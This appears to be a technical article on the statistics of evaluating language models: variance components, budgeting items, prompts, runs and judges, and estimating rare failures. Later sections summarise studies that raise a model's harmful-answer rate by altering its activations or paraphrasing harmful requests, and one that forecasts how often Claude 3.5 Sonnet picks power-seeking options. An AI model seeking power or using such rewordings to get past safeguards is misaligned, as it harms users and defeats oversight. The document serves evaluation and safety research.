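
A study's choice of models affects its conclusion as much as its choice of prompts. In the originality data, removing Gemini 3 Pro, which scored well above the rest, lowers the variance of the models' average scores from 0.033 to 0.016 and the coefficient for one prompt and one response from about 0.6 to about 0.4.

Fluency is a more extreme case. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per response, while the other ten models each averaged fewer than 50. With all 12 models, run noise is about two-thirds as large as the variance between the models' averages. Without GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, the variance between models falls by about 95% and run noise by only about 60%, which leaves run noise more than four times as large as the variance between models.

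Adding a very weak model raises the generalizability coefficient, just as adding a very strong one does. Suppose five models have true averages of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, and the evaluation has a relative standard error of 3.5 points, as with 200 items and one prompt variant in the invented example. The variance between the models is 2.5 squared points and the relative error variance is about 12, so the coefficient is 0.17. Adding a model that averages 40% raises the variance between models to 173 and the coefficient to 0.93, but the evaluation is no better than before at telling 73% from 74%.

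### How often one prompt variant reverses two models

For a decision between two particular models, the chance of getting them in the wrong order is easier to interpret than a share of variance. Suppose their true averages are 3 points apart, and an evaluator tests both with one shared prompt variant. The invented model × prompt component of 0.0006, or 6 squared points, counts once for each model, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the probability that the prompt alone reverses the order is

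$$\Phi\left(-\frac{3}{\sqrt{2 \times 6}}\right) = \Phi(-0.87) \approx 0.19$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a finite number of items, the other parts of the relative error raise this chance.

| True gap | One variant, unlimited items | One variant, 200 items | Five variants, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39% | 42% | 36% |
| 3 points | 19% | 27% | 14% |
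| 5 points | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| 10 points | 0.2% | 2% | less than 0.1% |

The last two columns assume one run for each item and variant. No design in the table can reliably order models 1 point apart, but even 200 items with one variant will usually order models 10 points apart correctly. This fits the ranking changes in Brittlebench, which included swaps between models with almost equal scores. With Messing's larger model × scaffold effect of 3.5 points, using a single shared scaffold would reverse a true 3-point gap 27% of the time.

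Leaderboards show measured gaps rather than true ones. Large measured gaps tend to include some luck, so the true gap is smaller on average and a measured lead is more likely to be wrong. If the models come from the invented population, where true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, a model with a measured lead of 3 points on 200 items and one variant has about a 31% chance of being the weaker one.

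### Gaps that survive a change of protocol

These probabilities treat prompt variants as a random sample. When reports normally name the difference between two settings, such as whether the prompt includes solved examples, an evaluator can check the gap separately in each. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, call such a setting a protocol. They average over wordings and answer orders, which reports seldom name, but keep results with no examples (zero-shot) separate from those with two (two-shot). They decide which facets to average over before looking at the data, and treat a facet as a protocol when in doubt.

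They tested 15 small open models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, and 11 of them on questions from three other benchmarks. Each protocol had 16 prompts, which combined four wordings with four orders of the answer options. The models' most probable answer letter counted as their answer, so there was almost no run noise. For each pair of models, the method has three steps:

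1. On every item, subtract one model's accuracy over the 16 prompts from the other's, separately for each protocol.
2. Average these differences over the items and calculate a confidence interval for each protocol. The intervals are wide enough that all those on a benchmark should contain their true gaps together 95% of the time. On ARC-Easy, this means 3.5 standard errors either way instead of about 2.
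3. Name a winner only if the intervals for both protocols exclude zero on the same side.

Across the four benchmarks, the method identified a winner for 221 of 270 pairs. It gave no verdict for 33 pairs because at least one interval included zero. The other 16 pairs had a clear winner in each protocol, but the winner changed between protocols. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples.

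Averaging the two protocols would have hidden this reversal, because the average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. Pooled analysis produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs. But pooling detects more true differences when the protocols agree. In simulations where the models kept the same order, it found a winner for nearly all pairs, while the separate analysis was correct for 89.5%. When the true gaps were close to zero, the figures were 33.3% for pooling and 4.5% for the separate analysis.

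The 16 reversals are not independent evidence that examples change rankings, because 15 of them involve Llama-3.2-3B. That model's average accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included examples. Li and Ni wrote the two examples directly into the text before each question. When they presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat, with the answer options in their original order, the model's accuracy was about 89%, so the drop came from the format of the examples. Every two-shot prompt in the main comparison used the same two examples in the same format, so the intervals do not show how much another set or format would change the gap.

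The intervals also treat the 16 prompts as fixed and account only for the choice of items. To test whether the winners depended on wording, Li and Ni repeated the analysis with two of the four wordings and checked the results on the other two. The winner changed in 34 of 1,324 checks (2.6%). With four newly written wordings, it changed for one of 93 pairs on ARC-Easy. These rates are low partly because the models varied widely, with average accuracy on ARC-Easy ranging from 25% (chance level) to 96%. Closely matched models would switch places more often or have no clear winner.

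## Dividing an evaluation budget among items, prompts, runs and judges

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on new items, more prompt variants, repeated runs or extra judges. A D study compares these options before anyone pays for them. The relative-error formula for crossed designs, given earlier, is one case of a more general rule:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \sum_e \frac{\sigma^2_{me}}{n_e}$$

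where *e* stands for each facet and combination of facets, including runs, $\sigma^2_{me}$ is the variance of its interaction with the model, and $n_e$ is the number of separate draws of that effect in a model's average. In a crossed design, $n_e$ is a product such as $n_i n_p$. In other designs, the analyst simply counts the draws.

### Four ways to spend 1,000 calls

The table applies this formula to the invented components used earlier. Each design uses 1,000 calls per model, and all models get the same items and prompts. The middle columns show the divisors.

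| Design | Model × item | Model × prompt | Model × item × prompt | Run noise | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 5 runs | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 200 items, 5 prompts, 1 run | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 items divided among 5 prompts | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

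Run noise contributes the same amount to every row because every design includes 1,000 runs. Repeating each item five times therefore reduces run noise no more than using new items or prompts would, and it does not change the other components.

In the last design, each prompt variant has its own 200 items, so the average covers 1,000 items, as in the second design, and five prompts, as in the third. A fully crossed design with five prompts would need about 2,300 calls per model to be as precise. Dividing the 1,000 items among 20 prompts instead of five would lower the standard error to 1.2 points without extra calls.

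Dividing items among prompts requires enough items. If a benchmark has only 200, the evaluator has to use them more than once, and a new prompt is then more useful than a rerun. When the number of items is flexible but the design has to be crossed, with one run per combination and *B* calls per model, the best number of prompts is

$$n_p = \sqrt{\frac{B\,\sigma^2_{mp}}{\sigma^2_{mi}}}$$

For 1,000 calls, the best number of prompts is 3.9. Four prompts with 250 items each give almost the same standard error as five prompts with 200 each. The best number grows with the square root of the budget, so for 10,000 calls it is about 12.

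### Crossed pilots and divided evaluations

The most precise design in the table is poorly suited to estimating variance components. Each model answers each item once, under one prompt, so the analyst can estimate only the total of the model × item effect, the three-way interaction and run noise, which is 0.1215 in the invented example. More runs would reduce a 0.06 portion of that total, and more prompts would reduce a 0.0815 portion, but the analyst can't estimate either portion from this design's data.

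A crossed pilot separates these effects by giving the same items to the same models under several prompts, with at least two runs of each combination. Stanford AIMS Lab writes in its discussion of model selection that the design determines which questions an analyst can ask. The main evaluation only has to estimate the models' averages precisely, so it can use new items instead of repeating old ones.

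When each prompt has its own group of items, an evaluator can still estimate the total error, including the effects of both items and prompts. The evaluator calculates the gap between two models in each group, then divides the standard deviation of those gaps by the square root of the number of groups to get the standard error. With five groups this estimate is rough, so a 95% interval has to extend 2.8 standard errors each way instead of about two. With 20 groups the multiplier is 2.1, which is another reason to use many prompts when they are easy to write.

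### The cost of extra judges

When a judge grades the answers, generating a new answer and regrading an existing one cost different amounts. The relative error has the same form as before, with judges in place of prompt variants. Suppose an answer costs 4 cents to generate and 1 cent to grade, and the evaluator has $10 per model. Suppose also that the model × item component, including run noise, is 0.10, the model × judge component is 0.0006, and disagreement about single answers contributes 0.02. Run noise is included in the model × item component because having a second judge grade the same answer doesn't average it out.

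| Grading | Items affordable | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge grades everything | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 2 judges grade everything | 166 | 3.1 points |
| 3 judges grade everything | 142 | 3.1 points |
| 5 judges grade everything | 111 | 3.3 points |
| 5 judges grade a fifth of the items each | 200 | 2.7 points |

Adding a second judge improves precision even though it means using 34 fewer items, but adding a fifth reduces precision overall. With $100 per model, the best crossed design would have about eight judges, because there would already be plenty of items and the model × judge component would be the main source of error.

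Dividing the items among the judges works best for comparing models' average scores over many items, provided that the same judge grades every model's answer to a given item. The judge's strictness then cancels in the comparison. Grading each answer reliably still requires several judges per answer.

### Messing's tests on AILuminate and MMLU

Messing applied this method to real evaluations. His variance formula is for the level of an average score, so it includes item difficulty.

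For AILuminate, he projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs. The starting point had 141 responses, one judge, one wording of the judge's instructions and no repeated gradings. Grading fewer responses with more judges, at the same cost, would lower the standard error by 9%. Keeping all 141 responses and using three judges with three wordings each would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight gradings of each combination, would cost 120 times as much as the starting point and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

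Nine times as many independent observations would have lowered the standard error by 67%. The projected reduction is smaller because the number of responses stays at 141. The full design adds wordings and repeated gradings but no judges, so the largest component, differences in strictness among judges, stays the same.

These reductions are projections, and with only three judges in the data, the size of the saving is uncertain.

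MMLU allows a stronger test, because its answer key provides an accuracy figure to compare with. Messing simulated evaluations by drawing from a large set of stored answers to 200 questions, and compared three ways of spending the same budget:

- One prompt with three runs of every question.
- One prompt with one run, using as many questions as possible.
- A D-study design, which started from a pilot of 30 questions and bought questions, prompts or runs according to the estimated components.

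The design with three runs had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the D-study design at every budget. The single-run design did well at small budgets because the D-study design also added questions first. The single-run design's error stopped falling once it had used all 200 questions. The D-study design then added prompts, and at larger budgets its error was about half that of the single-run design.

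That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the single-run design could not use the rest of its budget. It shows that prompts are worth adding after the questions run out, but not that a D study halves the error of an evaluation with plenty of unused questions. The reduction in error was probably also small in percentage points, since average accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

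*The Dice Roll Method* gives more direct evidence that pilot data can predict the effect of repetition. It registered 39 predictions in advance and checked them on three existing collections of repeated model answers, where 37 held fully and two held in part. These results support the arithmetic of averaging repeated answers more than they support claims about prompts or judges that a pilot did not include.

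### Which average an interval should contain

A D study also gives a confidence interval, but the interval is correct only for the average the analyst meant to estimate. Messing's test on Chatbot Arena involves three such averages.

| Intended claim | What the interval has to allow for |
|---|---|
| This judge with this prompt | Choice of matches |
| The average over these 3 judges and 5 prompts | Choice of matches, after averaging the 15 scores for each match |
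| Other judges and prompts of the same kinds | Choice of matches, judges and prompts |

The usual interval from one judge and one prompt is correct for the first claim. Messing tested it against the second claim, which is why its coverage fell from about right with 100 matches to 78% with 2,000.

Small differences between configurations are enough to cause this. If each match counts as one or zero, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between configurations would produce roughly the coverage Messing found at both sample sizes. With 100 matches, the standard error from the choice of matches is 4.9 points, so the extra 1.4 hardly matters. With 2,000 matches, that standard error falls to 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.4 points the interval leaves out. By the same calculation, coverage would fall to about 49% with 10,000 matches.

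Messing designed his interval for the third claim, so it is too wide for the second. An evaluator interested only in the fixed panel should resample the matches and keep the judges and prompts as they are, as Messing recommends.

Neither test shows whether the wide interval works for new judges. Testing that would require leaving some judges out of the analysis, calculating the interval from the rest and checking whether it contains the average over a larger set of judges, and three judges are too few to do this.

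Averaging over the 15 configurations, which takes 15 times as many gradings, also made the verdicts on single matches more accurate, but the gain depended heavily on the scoring format. When judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, agreement with the human voter rose from 67.0% for one judge to 72.5% for the average. When judges picked a winner directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### When repeated runs are worth the money

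Messing found that repeated runs added almost nothing, while Wang found that averaging over runs could greatly reduce the smallest difference an evaluator can detect. Both results follow from the D-study formula. Messing was estimating the level of a score and could usually add new items, whereas Wang compared pairs of models on benchmarks with a fixed number of items.

The next table shows this for 200 items under one fixed prompt, using the invented components. The last row assumes that two versions of a model differ in their particular strengths only a tenth as much as two unrelated models do.

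| Quantity to estimate | 200 items, 1 run | 200 items, 10 runs | 2,000 items, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Gap between two unrelated models | 3.5 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap between two similar models | 2.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Ten runs per item reduce the standard error of a single score by only 14%, because most of that error comes from the choice of items. They reduce the standard error of the gap between similar models by 57%, because the same items are easy or hard for both models and nearly all the remaining error is run noise. In every row of the table, adding items reduces the standard error more than adding runs. However, a developer comparing two versions of a model on HumanEval has only its 164 problems, and for that comparison ten runs achieve most of the reduction that ten times as many items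 would.

Sometimes new items are available but expensive, for example because an expert has to write them or because each needs its own software environment. If a new item costs $c_i$ to create and each run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per item is

$$n_r = \sqrt{\frac{c_i}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variance that only new items can reduce. For unrelated models in the invented example, the two variances are almost equal. If an item costs 20 times as much as a run, four or five runs per item are best. If items are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run.

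An evaluator who has run out of items should consider new prompts before reruns, since each new prompt also provides a new run. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models on eight sets of simple language and reasoning questions. They asked each question 20 times in its original form, then another 20 times with a different rewording or reformatting each time. The error bars were markedly smaller with the varied prompts. On some tasks, accuracy under the original wording differed from the average over the variants by up to 15 points, which rerunning the original prompt could not have revealed.

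Reruns are the right purchase when the prompt really is fixed, as it is for a company that has already written its system prompt.

### Items that share a source

So far, every item has counted as a separate draw, but many benchmarks take several items from one source, such as a reading passage, a software repository or a template that fills in new names and numbers. An evaluator then has to choose the number of sources as well as the number of items. Qiu (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026) tested whether earlier data can predict the effect of that choice.

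Qiu's main example is GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many versions of each. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered them. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the model's score varied from one set to the next.

| Set of 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
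| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about equally wide in all four cases because its formula uses only the number of problems and the spread of their scores.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

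$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of items from each source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of item variance that comes from differences between sources. In Qiu's pilot data, ρ was 0.74, so a second problem from the same template added little information. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7. The 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the standard error is √7.7 ≈ 2.8 times what the usual formula gives.

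The measured ratio between the last and first rows is larger, about 3.5, because GSM-Symbolic has a limited number of templates. A set of 100 templates uses a large share of them, so two such sets overlap and their scores differ less than the formula assumes. When Qiu corrected for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49, against 3.52 measured on questions that the pilot had not included. These are medians over 20 splits of the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

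An evaluator choosing between designs for this benchmark needs the corrected ratio of 3.5. If the evaluator already has results from ten templates and wants an interval for a much larger supply of similar problems, they should widen the usual interval by a factor of 2.8.

With ρ at 0.74, adding problems per template does little to reduce the standard deviation. Going from five to ten lowers it by only about 2% but doubles the number of calls.

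Sources matter far less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. For a typical system, ρ was only about 0.04. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the two-repository sample was about as precise as 26 random tasks. Drawing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it gives small repositories more weight than they have in the full benchmark. An interval based only on variance would not account for this bias.

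Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for grouped questions, work poorly when there are few groups. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole sources from the evaluated set. The method's 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. One repository cannot show how much repositories differ, just as one prompt cannot show how much prompts differ. Widening the interval with a ρ from earlier data raised coverage to at least 93% in all these cases.

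Qiu warns that 10-point differences between models can be noise when a problem set comes from ten templates. This is true if each model gets its own set. If all models answer the same problems, the shared difficulty of the templates cancels out, leaving only the tendency of particular models to do well on particular templates. Qiu used one model in his GSM-Symbolic experiment, so he couldn't measure how large that tendency is.

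### Giving uncertain items more runs

Evaluators normally give every item the same number of runs, although a model may answer one item correctly every time and another only half the time. On a fixed set of *N* items, the variance that run noise adds to the average is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation between runs on item *i* and $n_i$ is its number of runs. For a given total, this is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies it to repeated answers on a fixed benchmark.

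The reduction in variance depends on how much the items differ in run-to-run variability. If the model has a 100% chance of success on half the items and a 50% chance on the rest, Neyman allocation halves the variance from run noise, because the 100% items need no repeat runs. If the chances are 90% and 50%, it assigns five runs to each 50% item for every three to each 90% item, and the variance falls by only 6%.

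An evaluator doesn't know $\sigma_i$ in advance, and a few trial runs estimate it poorly. A model with a 90% chance of success on an item succeeds on all three trial runs 73% of the time, which makes the item look perfectly stable. *Speculative Evaluation* cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than equal allocation. The paper's method reduces this risk by pooling pilot evidence across tasks.

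Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, aim to minimize the worst error among many graded answers, which requires grading each answer a number of times proportional to the variance of its scores, $\sigma_i^2$. Their algorithm first grades every answer about 20 times. It then gives each further grading to the answer whose average score is least certain, measured by the estimated variance divided by the number of gradings so far.

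To test the algorithm, Saha and colleagues had two small judge models grade each of 1,000 answers 30 times on four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They then drew from those grades to simulate larger budgets. They report that the algorithm needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. Their results support this for four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, where 50,000 adaptive calls had a smaller worst error than 100,000 equally allocated calls. In the other four, the worst error with adaptive calls was still somewhat larger. They also chose the value of a setting that controls the length of the first phase because it worked well in these experiments, and a poor value removed most of the benefit.

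Even the smaller budget requires 50 gradings per answer, far more than is practical for most evaluations. The method is useful when every answer needs an accurate grade, for example when the grades will be used to train another model. It is less useful for estimating a benchmark average, because the error in the least accurately graded answer has little effect on the average.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with known prices and unknown variances, so that a cheap judge can be used for the answers it grades consistently. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs some answers whose grades people have checked.

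Adaptive allocation of runs reduces only run noise, not the error from the choice of items or prompts, so it is most useful on a fixed benchmark where each run is expensive. The evaluator also has to average the runs for each item before averaging over items. Pooling all the runs would give uncertain items more weight because they received more runs.

### From pilot to evaluation

A pilot should vary whatever will vary in use. Messing recommends a small crossed study with the prompts and a broad set of the judges that the evaluator might use. Prompts that change the answer format or the amount of reasoning belong in separate conditions.

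Each combination in a pilot needs at least two runs so that run noise can be estimated and subtracted. Otherwise, noise in the averages looks like an effect of the prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by sending judges identical prompts under different labels, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two runs per combination, the uncorrected estimate for one judge was 0.041 on their scale of disagreement. After they subtracted run noise, it was −0.005. In another comparison, the correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to its prompt. Anand uses three repetitions per combination.

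Estimates of some variance components from a small pilot are very poor, as seen earlier in the intervals for three or five prompts, but these errors make the chosen design only slightly less precise. Suppose an evaluator planning a crossed design for 1,000 calls underestimates the model × prompt component by a factor of four. The evaluator would then use two prompts instead of four, and the true standard error would be 2.15 points instead of 1.98. Overestimating the component by the same factor would lead to eight prompts and a standard error of 2.18 points. The errors affect the reported standard error much more. The evaluator who underestimated the component would report 1.5 points instead of 2.15.

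Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources, with several items from each. With six source questions in the pilot, his predictions for GSM-Symbolic ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high. His pilot required 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems with 16 attempts each. He concludes that such a pilot is not worthwhile for a single evaluation, but it is worthwhile when a developer tests many versions of a model or when earlier results exist. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems predicted the effect of concentrating tasks almost as well as those of ten.

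An evaluator can combine this advice as follows:

1. Decide whether the result is a comparison or a score level, and which items, prompts and judges it should apply to.
2. Look for earlier results that include every item's score. Check that they vary the facets in question, since old results with one prompt reveal nothing about prompts.
3. If there are none, run a crossed pilot on at least two models, with at least two runs of each combination. When items share sources, keep each source entirely in the pilot or entirely in the evaluation.
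4. Estimate the components, then repeat the estimate without each model, prompt and judge in turn. If a single one changes the recommended design, add more levels of that facet.
5. Calculate the error of every affordable design, including those that divide items among prompts or judges, and subtract the cost of the pilot from the budget.
6. Give all models the same items, prompts and judges, and calculate the final interval from the evaluation's own data where there are enough groups.

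Suppose the evaluator in the invented example wants a relative standard error of 2 points. A pilot with 40 items, five prompts and two runs takes 400 calls per model. If the pilot estimates the variance components accurately, the D study shows that about 330 new items divided among 20 prompts are enough. The pilot and the evaluation together take 730 calls per model, compared with 1,000 for the crossed design with 200 items and five prompts. The next evaluation of similar models needs no new pilot, so it takes 330.

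The pilot is harder to justify if the evaluator intends to use all 1,000 calls anyway. The pilot leaves 600 calls, and 600 items divided among 20 prompts give a standard error of 1.5 points. Without a pilot, 1,000 items divided in the same way give a standard error of 1.2 points, and the evaluator can still estimate that error from the 20 groups.

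## Rare failures and deliberately chosen configurations

The designs in the previous section minimise the error of an average score. A safety evaluator may worry more about a single system prompt or template under which a model fails often, and a variance component describes that situation poorly.

### One bad configuration in 20

Suppose a company runs a model in 20 configurations, each with its own system prompt and settings. The model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests in 19 of the configurations and to 5% of requests in the twentieth. If all the configurations get equal traffic, the average failure rate is 0.35%, and the standard deviation between configurations is about 1.1 percentage points. The bad configuration produces 72% of the failures, yet differences between configurations account for only about 3% of the variance in whether a single answer is harmful.

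A pilot with five random configurations has a 75% chance of missing the bad configuration. With plenty of requests, a pilot that misses it gives a failure rate of 0.1% and an estimated variance between configurations of 0. A pilot that includes it gives an average failure rate of 1.1% and an estimated variance of 4.8 squared points (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). The true variance is 1.2 squared points.

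Testing more configurations with fewer requests each is much more likely to find the bad one. With 100 requests for each of the 20 configurations, the bad one has a 96% chance of failing at least twice, compared with 0.5% for a good one. Spending the same 2,000 requests on five random configurations would miss the bad one 75% of the time. If these 20 are the only configurations the company uses, they are fixed deployment settings, and the evaluator has no reason to sample them. If they come from a large population in which 5% are bad, the evaluator needs 59 random configurations for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

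### Normal and heavier-tailed effects

A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives more than a third of configurations a negative failure rate. It also implies that about one configuration in 100,000 fails on at least 5% of requests, but the true figure is one in 20.

Working in log-odds keeps every rate between 0% and 100%, but it does not make the bad configuration any more plausible. The example has only two distinct rates, so the bad one lies a little over four standard deviations above the mean on any scale. A normal distribution fitted to the log-odds puts 95% of configurations' failure rates between 0.02% and 0.7%. Under this distribution, an evaluator would expect the worst of 20 configurations to fail on about 0.6% of requests.

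Under a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, about one configuration in 400 would be this bad. A mixture of two groups, one good and one bad, could fit the example exactly. But if the pilot contains only good configurations, the data cannot support any of these tails, and the forecast depends on the analyst's assumptions.

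### Estimating the distribution over prompt variants

An evaluator can estimate the whole distribution of a model's scores over prompt variants and report its quantiles instead of a variance. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, PromptEval, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. They suggest the median as a measure of typical performance, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for a user with no experience writing prompts.

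Testing 100 templates on every item would cost as much as 100 ordinary evaluations. PromptEval uses a small fraction of the combinations, chosen so that all templates get about the same number of answers, and so do all items. For one model, it then fits the equation

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ measures how well template *p* works and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item *i*. Educational testers call this the Rasch model. To score a template, PromptEval combines the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the items that the template has not yet posed.

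The method estimates the score for one template using answers under the other templates as well. Suppose a template gets five hard items and the model misses four. The raw average is 20%, but answers under other templates show that these items are hard, so the fitted equation attributes most of the low score to the items. A second version of the method also describes each template by features such as line breaks and colons, or by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), so that it can use similarities between templates too. Neither version includes an item × prompt interaction, and the proof that the estimates converge assumes that the equation is correct.

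Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on 15 open models and 100 templates for MMLU, treating each subject separately. A subject has about 250 questions on average, so evaluating two templates in full takes about 500 answers, which is five per template when spread across all 100. At 70% accuracy, the templates' raw averages would then have a standard deviation of about 20 points even if all the templates were equally good. PromptEval estimated the median accurately from 200 answers per subject, less than 1% of all combinations of template and question. Estimating the extreme quantiles, which safety evaluators usually need, required more answers.

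They also applied it to a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded four models under 100 versions of its instructions. With 2% of the possible gradings, the variant of the method that uses embeddings had an average error across the quantiles of 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for raw averages. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the instruction versions.

On MMLU as a whole, scores varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, most models' scores with their best and worst templates differed by about 10 points on average. For normally distributed scores, a range of 10 points over 100 templates corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points.

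Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) simplified the approach in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They count the correct answers under each template and assume that the templates' true accuracies come from a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. With 300 answers per subject on MMLU, the average error across quantiles was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for PromptEval without template features. PromptEval with template features was more accurate on BIG-Bench Hard and at larger budgets on MMLU. An error of 3.7 points is still large for a distribution that typically spans about 10 points, partly because 300 answers leave a standard error of two to three points in the overall average. The mixture also ignores differences in item difficulty.

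PromptEval analyses each model and task separately. *N²* (2025), a software package for filling gaps in tables, uses the same MMLU data to estimate a missing distribution from those of similar models and tasks. It recovered missing distributions in a test with 30% of the table missing.

A quantile can also miss a rare failure. In the example with 20 configurations, the 95% quantile of the failure rate is 0.1%, because exactly 95% of the configurations have that rate. An evaluator could estimate this quantile perfectly without learning about the bad configuration.

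### Failure rates too low to count directly

Estimating the rate of rare failures by counting them requires many answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that rate, takes about ten million answers. They tested three models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

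Kim and colleagues' method learns which input values tend to cause failures and samples those more often. To keep the estimated failure rate unbiased, it weights each answer by its input's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. This technique, importance sampling, reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, so the reduction applies to failures that an initial search can find.

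In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a harmful request. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from this version, and weighted them by their probability under the original. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

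They also had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Direct sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates gave consistent results. Ordinary paraphrases can therefore produce the kind of outlier in the invented example, at least for small open models.

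Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They define a probability distribution over prompts, then search it in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most severe answers and generates variations on them. If three stages in a row each keep the most severe 10%, a prompt drawn from the original distribution has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, chance of producing an answer severe enough to pass all three. Automated red-teaming also searches for severe failures, but it cannot estimate how common they are without tracking these probabilities. Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive answers to artificial strings of words, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often these failures occur in deployment.

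Another approach is to extrapolate from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability *p* that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large *n*

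$$\log n \approx c + d\,\psi_n$$

where *c* and *d* are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances, and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time. Changing the scale had not made the normal distribution safe to use in the tail.

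They repeated the test using 100,000 generated system prompts as the configurations. The prompts were for assistants in different industries and with different personalities. For each prompt, they measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose, for example, a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points with the line and 12 with the normal distribution. When no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

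Extrapolation works when failure rates rise gradually towards the worst case. An evaluator who had seen only configurations that fail on 0.1% of requests would have no trend to extend to a worst case of 5%.

### Reporting the best of K configurations

Variation between configurations also gives a developer a way to raise a published score. If a developer tests *K* configurations and reports only the best, the expected gain over a random one is

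$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma_{\text{config}}$$

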